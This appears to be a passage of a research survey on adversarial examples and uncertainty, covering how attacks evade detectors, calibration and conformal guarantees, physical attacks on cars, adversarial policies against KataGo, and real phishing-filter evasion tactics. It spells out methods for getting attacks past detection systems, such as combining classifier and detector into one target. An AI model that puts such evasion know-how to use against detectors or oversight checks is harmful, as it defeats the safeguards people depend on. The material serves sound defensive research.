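Training on noise reduced overconfidence on noise but not on noise that PGD had changed. ACET reduced both, and it lowered the confidence on adversarial examples without training on any. But adversarial examples were still hard to detect by their confidence, because a clean test image had a higher confidence than an adversarial example only 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. ACET also did not reduce overconfidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10.

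*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network, whose score outgrows the others far from the training data, and proves that the original classes cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence there. This guarantee does not cover adversarial examples, because they lie close to real images.

### Detectors and how attackers evade them

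Instead of relying on the softmax, a designer can build a separate detector that rejects inputs it classifies as adversarial. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test ten such detectors from seven papers. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attack that ignored the detectors. Attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector evaded all ten.

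One detector adds an eleventh class for adversarial examples and retrains the network to use it. It caught 98.5% of adversarial digits made for the original network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded on every digit, and the average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Another detector is a separate network whose output d is positive for suspicious inputs. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner joined the two networks into one, with an eleventh class whose score was

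(d + 1) · highest score among the ten ordinary classes

As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, the eleventh class has the highest score overall exactly when the detector would reject the input. An ordinary attack that targets one of the other ten labels therefore also evades the detector. The attack succeeded on every digit, with an average change of 2.31.

Some detectors caught attacks only because of a quirk in the data. Pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, and attacks tend to brighten them slightly, so a statistical test could pick out the attacked digits. The same test found no difference between attacked and clean images on CIFAR-10.

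Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, the one that held up best used uncertainty, and they called it the only one that was not completely broken. It runs the network 30 times, switching off a random selection of units each time (a technique called dropout), and rejects the input if the answers vary too much. It caught 75% of adversarial MNIST digits and 95% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner's first attack tailored to it failed, with 60% of the examples still detected. They then looked for changes that fooled many versions of the network with different units switched off, and evaded the detector 98% of the time. The changes had to be about five times larger than usual on CIFAR-10, though a person still could not see them. On MNIST, the average change was 3.68, which is close to visible.

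Researchers still propose new detectors. *Learning to Verify* (2026) proposes one and warns that a detector can look effective against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker includes the detector's score in the attack objective.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Rejecting a suspicious image sounds easier than working out what it originally showed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a detector is robust at radius ε around an image x. This means that it labels x correctly and that, at every point within ε, it either gives the correct label or rejects the input. The following procedure turns it into a classifier that always answers and is robust at radius ε/2:

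1. Run the detector on the possibly attacked input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all points within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and return the label it gives there.

If the attacker moved x by at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of the perturbed input and the detector accepts it. Any accepted point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so it has the correct label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

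The search would take far too long for a real network, so nobody can use this classifier, but the procedure is useful for checking published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9. If so, the procedure would give a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at radius 1.45, where the best classifier of the time had 30%. For 12 of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, the published claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The detectors' designers had mostly tested them against fixed attacks.

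This does not prove the claims false, since someone might find a way to gain robustness by using huge amounts of computation on each input. But Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the theory of Schmidt and colleagues and later experiments suggest that data limits robustness more than computation does. Certified defences fit his result closely. A certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, while a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

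A system that may reject inputs might withstand changes about twice as large as one that must classify every input, which is a modest gain. The proof requires a proper distance metric between images, so it does not cover attacks such as stickers, where the attacker can change one patch of the image freely.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. To make a prediction, it draws many sets of weights that fit the training data and averages the predictions from each set. Because these predictions can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, researchers hoped that Bayesian networks would resist attacks or at least be uncertain about the attacked inputs.

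In theory, averaging the predictions of many networks can protect against gradient attacks. Suppose inputs have two values, x1 and x2, but x2 is always zero in the training data. A linear score w1·x1 + w2·x2 can then fit the data with any value of w2. An attacker could fool a single network with w2 = 5 by changing x2. But if each value of w2 is as likely as its negative, the average score does not depend on x2. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for infinitely wide networks. Each network that fits the data perfectly has a counterpart with the opposite gradient in directions that leave the data, so the average gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. The proof assumes unlimited data that lie on a flat surface, and averaging over the exact distribution of weights.

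Experiments seemed to support the theorem. Bortolussi and colleagues reported 97.0% accuracy under PGD on MNIST for networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate practical way to draw the weights. Feng and colleagues examined the code and found that the attack averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of calculating the gradient of their averaged prediction, and that it applied the softmax twice. Many gradients were also zero because the scores were too large for the computer's arithmetic. With these errors corrected, accuracy under PGD fell to 2.19%. For a second, faster method of approximating the distribution, it fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem, but real networks evidently do not satisfy its assumptions closely enough.

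They then trained their own networks. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of three kinds of Bayesian network to between 4.2% and 5.3%, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary network of the same design.

To test whether uncertainty can reveal an attack, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and let the network reject the inputs it was least certain about. They measured its accuracy on the remaining images and averaged this over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. The best possible score was 87.5%, the worst was 12.5%, and random rejection would score 50%. The three CIFAR-10 networks scored between 20% and 23% under an attack that aimed only to change the label. They were more certain about the adversarial images than about the clean ones, so they tended to reject the clean images first. An attack that also lowered the uncertainty brought all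 three to about 20%. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better on MNIST, at 60%, but scored only 41% on pictures of clothing. It is also practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters.

Bayesian networks are more commonly used to recognise unfamiliar images, and attacks defeated this use too. When half the images were house numbers instead of CIFAR-10 photographs, the networks scored 78% to 81%. After PGD lowered their uncertainty about the house numbers, they scored 15%. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a Bayesian detector of fake videos, whose accuracy fell by an average of 93.53% under attack.

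### Attacks that leave the answer alone

An attacker can also change a network's confidence without changing the label it predicts. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) introduced an attack that lowers the network's confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, and found that this takes smaller changes to the input than an ordinary attack. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) reports that attacks on confidence often raised the calibration error more than tenfold while accuracy stayed the same. Existing detectors were also less reliable against them. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends these attacks to networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

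A proof that the label cannot change does not prevent this. The two-unit network with c = 12 is robust throughout its square, where the margin never falls below 1. The margin is 11 at the original input, giving a softmax confidence of 99.998%, but it drops to 1 at (3, −2), where the confidence is 73%. If the system referred every case below 90% confidence to a person, an attacker could trigger a referral without leaving the certified region.

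The harm from an attack on a network's confidence depends on how the system uses that confidence. Suppose a hospital's network reads 1,000 scans, gets 950 right, and passes the 100 least certain to a doctor. If those 100 include 40 of the 50 mistakes, the network handles the other 900 alone with 10 mistakes, an error rate of 1.1%. An attacker who raises the confidence of the mistakes and lowers that of 100 correct answers can send the doctor only correct cases. All 50 mistakes are then among the 900 scans the doctor doesn't check, and the error rate on those scans rises to 5.6%. The network's accuracy across all 1,000 scans is still 95%, so anyone who monitors only accuracy will not notice the attack.

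*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks, which hide mistakes, from underconfidence attacks, which make every answer look unreliable. Underconfidence attacks can give reviewers too many cases to check or lead them to ignore the system. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), raising the uncertainty of ordinary digits was easier than lowering the uncertainty of unfamiliar images. The attack on ordinary digits made a small Bayesian network nearly useless for distinguishing them from unfamiliar images.

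The attacker may even be the system's owner. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes how an institution could train a model to report artificially low confidence in its predictions for a chosen group of people, then cite caution as the reason for turning them away. It proposes a cryptographic audit that checks the model's calibration error without revealing the model. The audit works only if its test data include people from the affected group.

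Confidence can also be unreliable in language models, although attacks on them usually insert text instead of making small numerical changes. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that read a page and choose an action. When the page contained planted misleading text, the calibration error ranged from 6.9% to 52.8% across eight combinations of model and attack, and was above 38% in six of them. In one case with planted false evidence, accuracy was 36.6% and average confidence was 76.0%.

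### Whether adversarial training improves calibration

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* that a network's confidence tends to be less trustworthy on inputs that are easy to attack. They then trained networks with softer labels for these inputs, such as 90% "cat" instead of 100%. This made the networks' confidence better calibrated, even on data that differed from the training data.

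Studies disagree on whether adversarial training improves calibration. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compared robust networks with ordinary versions of the same designs and found that the robust ones were consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean images. A network can also be miscalibrated by being less confident than its accuracy justifies.

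In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) studied 326 ImageNet networks. In 11 matched pairs, calibration error on clean images rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068 with adversarial training, while accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. With so few pairs, this rise in calibration error could easily be due to chance. Across all 326 networks, they found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration. They note that earlier studies used fewer and older networks, which may explain some of the disagreement. Adversarial training therefore seems to have no dependable effect on calibration on clean images.

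Ordinary adversarial training may also fail to address underconfidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports that PGD produces only examples on which the network is overconfident. The paper therefore adds an attack that produces underconfident examples and trains on both kinds.

Poor calibration can in turn make a network look more robust than it is. Extreme confidence can leave an attack without a usable gradient, as in the example of a network that multiplies its scores by 1,000. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that some adversarially trained language classifiers owed part of their apparent robustness to such overconfidence. Rescaling these models' confidence with an ordinary temperature correction made attacks on them succeed much more often.

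### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one label with a confidence. It guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 80% or 90%, whether or not the network is calibrated. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes the standard procedure. A designer sets aside n labelled examples and gives each one a score that is high when the network did badly, for instance 1 minus the probability of the correct label. For a coverage of 1 − α, the cutoff is the score in position

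(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

counting from the smallest. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the cutoff.

For example, nine set-aside pictures might have the scores

0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

For 80% coverage, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is 0.70 and a label needs a probability of at least 30%. If the network gives a new picture 50% for "cat", 35% for "dog" and 15% for "fox", the set is {cat, dog}.

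If the new picture comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The score is at or below the cutoff in eight of those places, which gives the 80% guarantee. The 80% is an average over pictures, so coverage can be lower for difficult kinds of pictures and higher for easy ones.

An attacked picture does not come from the same source, because the attacker chose it after seeing how the network behaves. Suppose the correct label is "dog" and the attacker changes the probabilities to 68% for "cat", 20% for "dog" and 12% for "fox". The score of "dog" rises from 0.65 to 0.80, above the cutoff, so the set shrinks to {cat}, which looks more certain than before but is wrong.

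*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) found a similar failure when language models saw other models' wrong answers. Coverage fell most on questions where the model's confidence had been just above the threshold, and calibrating each model separately did not restore it.

### Restoring the guarantee

If a certificate bounds how far an attack can move any score, raising the cutoff by that amount restores the coverage guarantee. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains that whenever the ordinary set for the clean input contains the correct label, the enlarged set for the attacked input must contain it too, so coverage under attack is at least as high as ordinary coverage on clean inputs.

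In the example, suppose no allowed change can move a score by more than 0.20. The cutoff becomes 0.90, and the attacked picture gets the set {cat, dog, fox}. The set includes the correct label again, but it now includes every other possible label too.

The limit can come from randomized smoothing. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with showing in 2022 that standard coverage fails under ℓ2 attacks and with combining the two methods. If the score is an average over noisy copies, the smoothing theorem limits its change, and a cutoff q becomes

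Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ )

where r is the attack radius, σ is the noise level and Φ undoes Φ⁻¹. With r half as large as σ, a cutoff of 0.70 rises to 0.85. With r equal to σ, it rises to 0.94, so the set includes every label with an average probability of at least 6%. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) notes that this method often produces overly large sets. Later work by Yan and colleagues reduced their size by transforming the scores and by training the network with the sets in mind.

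Estimating an average score takes many noisy copies of each input. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* uses only one noisy copy and certifies the whole procedure instead of each score. The prediction set either contains the correct label or doesn't, and the smoothing theorem limits how far an attack can lower the probability that it does. If the attack radius r is half the noise's standard deviation σ, a designer who wants 90% coverage under attack can calibrate for 96.3% coverage on unattacked inputs.

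A verifier or a Lipschitz constant can also supply the limit on the scores. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) shows that a designer can keep the sets small, rather than enlarging them, and use this limit to calculate how far their coverage could fall for every attack radius at once.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applies conformal prediction to network traffic. One version calculates the score only from a description of the traffic that the attacker's permitted changes do not alter. The attacker therefore cannot change the score, so the cutoff does not need to rise. This works only if the description still contains enough information to recognise an intrusion.

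### Certified calibration

A certificate for calibration must limit the calibration error under every allowed attack. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) starts with guarantees that, for each input, no allowed attack can change the predicted label or move the confidence outside known limits. The remaining task is to find the worst calibration error an attacker can cause within those limits.

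The worst-case calibration error can be much larger than the change in any one confidence. Suppose a network gives 100 answers with 90% confidence each and 90 are right, so the calibration error is zero. An attacker who can move each confidence by 10 points lowers the right answers to 80% and raises the wrong ones to 100%. The answers at 80% confidence are now all right, a gap of 20 points, and those at 100% are all wrong, a gap of 100 points. The calibration error is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 points.

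Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, proposed a simpler bound for medical images. For each confidence bin, they add three numbers:

gap on clean images + √( ln(2/0.05) / 2m ) + L · R

Here m is the number of images in the bin, L is an estimate of how fast the confidence can change, and R is the ℓ2 radius. The middle term allows for sampling error and is about 6 points with 500 images. On eight medical tasks with R = 0.1, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins under noise and four standard attacks, compared with fewer than half for two simpler methods. On three other tasks, where the test images differed from the calibration images, it held much less often, in as few as 23% of bins for one network.

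The bound is an estimate, not a proof, despite the word "certified" in the paper's title. Fillioux and colleagues take L from the gradient at the original image, but the confidence may change faster elsewhere in the ball. The sampling term also does not cover a fall in accuracy caused by the attack. The 2024 method excludes such a fall by requiring certified labels. The bounds are loose, typically 30 to 50 points away from the actual gap on the eight tasks. The attacks in the test were aimed at the label, so an attack designed to distort the confidence might break the bound more often.

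Even without an attacker, calibration is hard to certify. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needed about 10 million samples, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, to determine the calibration error to within about 0.02.

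## Tests on physical objects and evidence from systems in use

Most of the attacks described so far change the pixel values in an image file. An attacker trying to fool a car's camera can usually change only the scene in front of it, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, and cannot control the distance, angle or light. Proofs for small radii do not cover such changes.

Evidence about how much such attacks matter comes in three grades. In a staged test on a research model, researchers attack a network that they trained or downloaded, often with full knowledge of its weights. In a staged test on a commercial product, they attack a system whose other components may stop the attack. A recorded attack by a real adversary is stronger evidence of danger than either test, because it shows that somebody had both the means and a reason to attack. Published lists of "real-world" cases often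 mix these grades. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS, and separates those in which academics attacked a production system without malice.

### Making a change survive the camera

Road signs are difficult to attack because a car's distance and angle to the sign change as it approaches, and the light and weather vary too. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that the attacker also cannot alter the background, that printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and that a camera may not register a very faint change. Physical changes are therefore usually visible, and the attacker tries to make them look harmless.

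Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, handle the varying conditions by optimising over many views at once. Let t be a randomly chosen way of viewing the object, including the angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and let t(x′) be the resulting picture of the altered object x′. The attack looks for the x′ that maximises

average over t of [ log P( wrong label | t(x′) ) − λ · distance between t(x′) and t(x) ]

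where P is the network's probability for the label the attacker wants and λ sets the penalty for visible change. At each step, the attack draws new simulated views and follows their average gradient, so a change that works from only one angle scores badly. A wider range of views generally requires a larger change.

Athalye and colleagues used this method to design a surface pattern for a 3D-printed turtle, then photographed the turtle 100 times from different viewpoints. A standard ImageNet network labelled it "rifle", a target picked at random, in 82 photographs and classified it correctly in 2. The attack was less reliable on a printed baseball, which the network labelled "espresso" in 59 photographs and classified correctly in 10. Both tests used white-box attacks on a research model.

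### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues used black and white stickers that resemble graffiti to alter road signs, optimising the changes over both real photographs and simulated views of the signs. They photographed a stop sign with these stickers from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. Their classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign every time, although from one position its confidence was only 37%, compared with 31% for "stop". In video from a car moving at up to 20 mph, it made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

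These results from 2017 are still widely cited, but they come from a classifier that Eykholt and colleagues built and whose weights they knew. It recognised only 17 kinds of sign. They also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign first. When they cropped the pictures partly at random, the classifier labelled the sign as the speed limit about 70% of the time, though it still got the sign wrong about 90% of the time.

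### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes its attack as the first successful physical one on a commercial classification system. Success on one system is weak evidence about other cars, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four 2023 or 2024 car models from popular brands. Two of the cars display stop signs to the driver and three display speed limits, for a total of five functions to attack.

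Researchers tried to hide traffic signs from cars with three published attacks, including that of Eykholt and colleagues. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two research networks and relied on it transferring to the cars. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times. Two worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies, where the same attacks were transferred between research models.

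Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function. One used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest published transfer rate of the three attacks, at 18.9%. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed against every car. Success against research models therefore poorly predicted which attack would fool a commercial car.

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the low success rate is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory every time. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect it. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack has a 90% probability of success at each, the sign stays hidden on only 35% of approaches. Memory helps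 an attacker who puts up a fake sign, because the car needs to detect it only once. If the car had a 10% probability of detecting the fake at each of ten independent chances, it would do so at least once on 65% of approaches.

When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50% to 90%, roughly, to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network. But memory does not explain why some cars resisted the attacks and another did not, because the car that was fooled remembers stop signs and the only car without a memory resisted every attack.

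Some of the 28 failures may be due to chance, because an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. All the tests took place at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. They used fixed attacks, so someone who bought the car and adjusted the stickers after each failure might do better.

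### Stripes that mislead depth estimates

Many robots and some vehicles judge distance with two cameras side by side. The system finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. Suppose the distance in metres is 70 divided by the shift in pixels. An object 7 metres away then shifts by 10 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 6 and 14 pixels match just as well, and the system may place it at 11.7 or 5 metres.

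In September 2026, researchers led by Sara Rampazzi showed that they could trick a real vehicle by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of another car, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The vehicle's perception system judged part of that car to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Neural networks and traditional depth algorithms both had the weakness, so it comes partly from how stereo vision works, not only from learned weights. A striped fence could cause the same error without an attacker.

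The researchers worked in simulation and at a controlled test site, and the university's announcement gives no success rates. Repetition alone does not always work. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a plain repeated pattern, placed 7 metres away, was estimated to be 7.1 metres away, and optimises the pattern to get a stronger effect. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covers a whole object with a texture so that the object blends into the background in the depth estimate.

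Rampazzi's group also developed defences that address the cause. In the defence for traditional algorithms, the software recognises a repeated pattern and avoids choosing the wrong match. Earlier in the year, the group had found a different weakness in thermal cameras. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026) describes how heat sources can make them miss real obstacles or detect false ones.

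Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list eight ways to attack a car's vision system, including physical attacks, tampering with its training data and stealing its model. They consider the sensor inputs the most exposed part in practice, because a patch, a printed sign or a light source costs little and requires no access to the software. In one test they describe, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. They base their assessment on how much access and effort each attack needs, not on how often it has been carried out. The two fatal crashes they mention, involving a Tesla in Florida and an Uber test car in Arizona, were accidents rather than attacks.

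Gupta and Passerone also warn that results are hard to compare because studies use different datasets, attackers and measures. For example, the 84.8% for the stop-sign stickers is a share of video frames, while the 6.67% for commercial cars is a share of whole drives past a sign, so the difference between them does not measure how much safer the commercial cars are.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

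Highly capable systems can also have these failures. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. The best Go programs play far better than any person, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained specifically to beat such programs. These attackers make legal moves instead of small changes to an input, but they similarly search for the positions their opponent handles worst.

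The best-known attack on Go programs lets the program build a ring of stones around a small group. The program treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Although the attacker loses to human amateurs, it beat a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was already in place, because KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker, then trained the program to beat it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the network design caused the weakness. The developer's extra training stopped the original attack completely, and the program trained in nine rounds beat nearly all the attackers from earlier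 rounds. But Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers that could query each program's network but not see its weights.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's extra training, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's extra training, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's extra training, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
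| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Searching about 64 positions per move is enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. Searching more helped against some attacks. The attacker with an 81% win rate won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, and training the "gift" attacker took 6%. A human expert can carry out several of the attacks by hand.

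Robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because an attacker has few legal moves to choose from and a program does not have to give up ordinary strength to resist attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training programs against copies of themselves, which rarely reach the positions that expose it, but they did not test this. Their results show that very high average skill does not guarantee reliable play in the worst case. Tseng and colleagues note that large language models also fail on inputs optimised against them, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites attacks on vision-language models that control robots.

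### How real attackers evade filters

Phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, are a good place to look for real attacks because their makers profit when one gets past a filter. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined the logs of a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to find logos and login forms. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages imitating 40 commonly targeted sites as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, then worked out why the detector had marked them as uncertain.

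| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Some pages used several tactics, and anyone with an image editor could carry out most of them. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably had not used gradients, but they could not be certain, because a finished page does not show how it was made. The sample may also miss the most successful attacks, because it contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A gradient attack can make the detector confidently wrong, and the analysts would never have seen those pages.

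Attackers have an economic reason to prefer simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that building a tool to produce many different attacks with no obvious feature in common is more expensive than optimising an adversarial example. He adds that many simpler attacks already get through.

The rest of the system also makes gradient attacks less useful. Facebook checks a post for spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too quickly. Only the last examines the content with the kind of network that researchers usually attack. A black-box attack that sends thousands of queries in a short time would probably fail at the first layer. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible.

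In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors, which returned only a probability and no gradients. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners used just 320 queries, but the attack took two experts 42 days, partly because they waited to see how other teams did. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries, probably with much less human work. Researchers often measure the effort behind a black-box attack by the number of queries, which can be misleading because it leaves out human work.

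Similar evidence comes from other security filters. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports a staged test that uses gradients, but acknowledges that a real attacker might try random variations and keep the best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It adds that outsiders normally cannot query such a detector.

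Physical patterns have also begun to appear outside research. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) reports that the security researcher Bill Swearingen creates patterns for clothing and car wraps that can hinder some surveillance algorithms.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Attacks may be more common than these counts, because an attack is reported only if someone notices the failure, recognises it as deliberate and makes it public. If each step happened one time in ten, only one attack in a thousand would appear in the database.

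Each step can easily fail. A filter that lets a phishing page through raises no alarm, and when stickers make a car miss a stop sign, the failure may look like one caused by dirt. Companies may also prefer not to disclose a weakness. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturer which of its functions they had fooled, but their agreement with the companies prevents them from naming the car.

The Go program KataGo had a serious flaw that apparently went unnoticed for about three years. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports no known case of anyone exploiting its weaknesses before 2022, even though the right opponent could beat it in 97% of games.

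The record also reflects what attackers currently need. They blur logos because it works, and a filter that stopped such tricks would give them more reason to try optimised attacks. Those attacks may also be getting easier to produce, since the language-model agents that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2025 could already break some published defences without human help.

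## What users, engineers and regulators accept as grounds for trust

People may rely on a network because it has always been right when they checked, because it reports high confidence, or because its maker says it passed a test. Whether they should rely on it depends on the evidence, which may not justify their trust. A doctor who has seen a network read 300 ordinary scans correctly has good evidence about ordinary scans but almost none about scans that an attacker has altered. Users of the Go program KataGo had seen years of superb play before its flaw was discovered.

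### How people's trust responds to attacks

Few researchers have tested how people's trust changes when they see a network fooled. In *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025), Fan, Zhang and Yuan searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt seriously with human factors, four of which concerned trust in AI. They narrowed the list by keywords and an automatic comparison of abstracts before anyone checked the papers, so they may have missed some, but even 90 papers on human factors would be less than 1% of the list. The experiments that briefly showed people altered pictures tested whether the pictures misled them, but did not measure whether they would keep trusting a network.

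Most of what is known comes from studies of AI advice that involved no attacker. According to the review by Fan and colleagues, people rely more on a system as its accuracy rises, and a few conspicuous errors often make them hesitate to use it again. People who are confident in their own judgement defer to it less, while people under time pressure tend to follow it. Some studies report more trust in AI on simple tasks, and others report more on complex ones. The review gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for these findings, so it supports at most the direction of each effect.

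A crude attack has less effect if users notice the errors and stop relying on the network. A patient attacker would wait until a run of correct answers had made users careless. Fan and colleagues simulated this and found that a few well-timed attacks could influence decisions more than frequent ones. But the users were also simulated, so the result depends on assumptions about how trust rises and falls.

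An experiment on trust has to measure trust in right and wrong answers separately. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which participants rate their trust in an AI system that gives either a right answer with a valid explanation or a wrong answer justified in the same format. Suppose people rate their trust at 4.0 out of 5 for right answers and 3.9 for wrong ones. If a warning about attacks lowers these ratings to 3.0 and 2.9, people have become more suspicious but no better at telling which answers to reject. However, this design tests misleading explanations rather than small changes to an input, and people may not act in line with their ratings.

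There also seems to be very little experimental evidence on whether people who see a network's confidence notice when an attacker has distorted it.

### From a proof to a reason for trust

Suppose a verifier has proved that a hospital's network reads 90% of the test scans correctly and keeps the same answer when each pixel value changes by up to 2/255. Four more claims have to be true before the hospital can use that result as a reason to trust an answer the network gives today.

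| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is the right one | Records of attacks and faults, and an analysis of who can alter a scan | Someone swaps two patients' files |
| The property covers the threat | Measurements of realistic changes, compared with the perturbation set | A new scanner makes every image brighter by 10/255 |
| The proof holds for the running system | A checked proof for the same weights, arithmetic and image preparation | The hospital's software resizes each scan first |
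| The input belongs to the tested range | Test scans from the same source, and a check on each new scan | The patient is a child and all the test scans were of adults |

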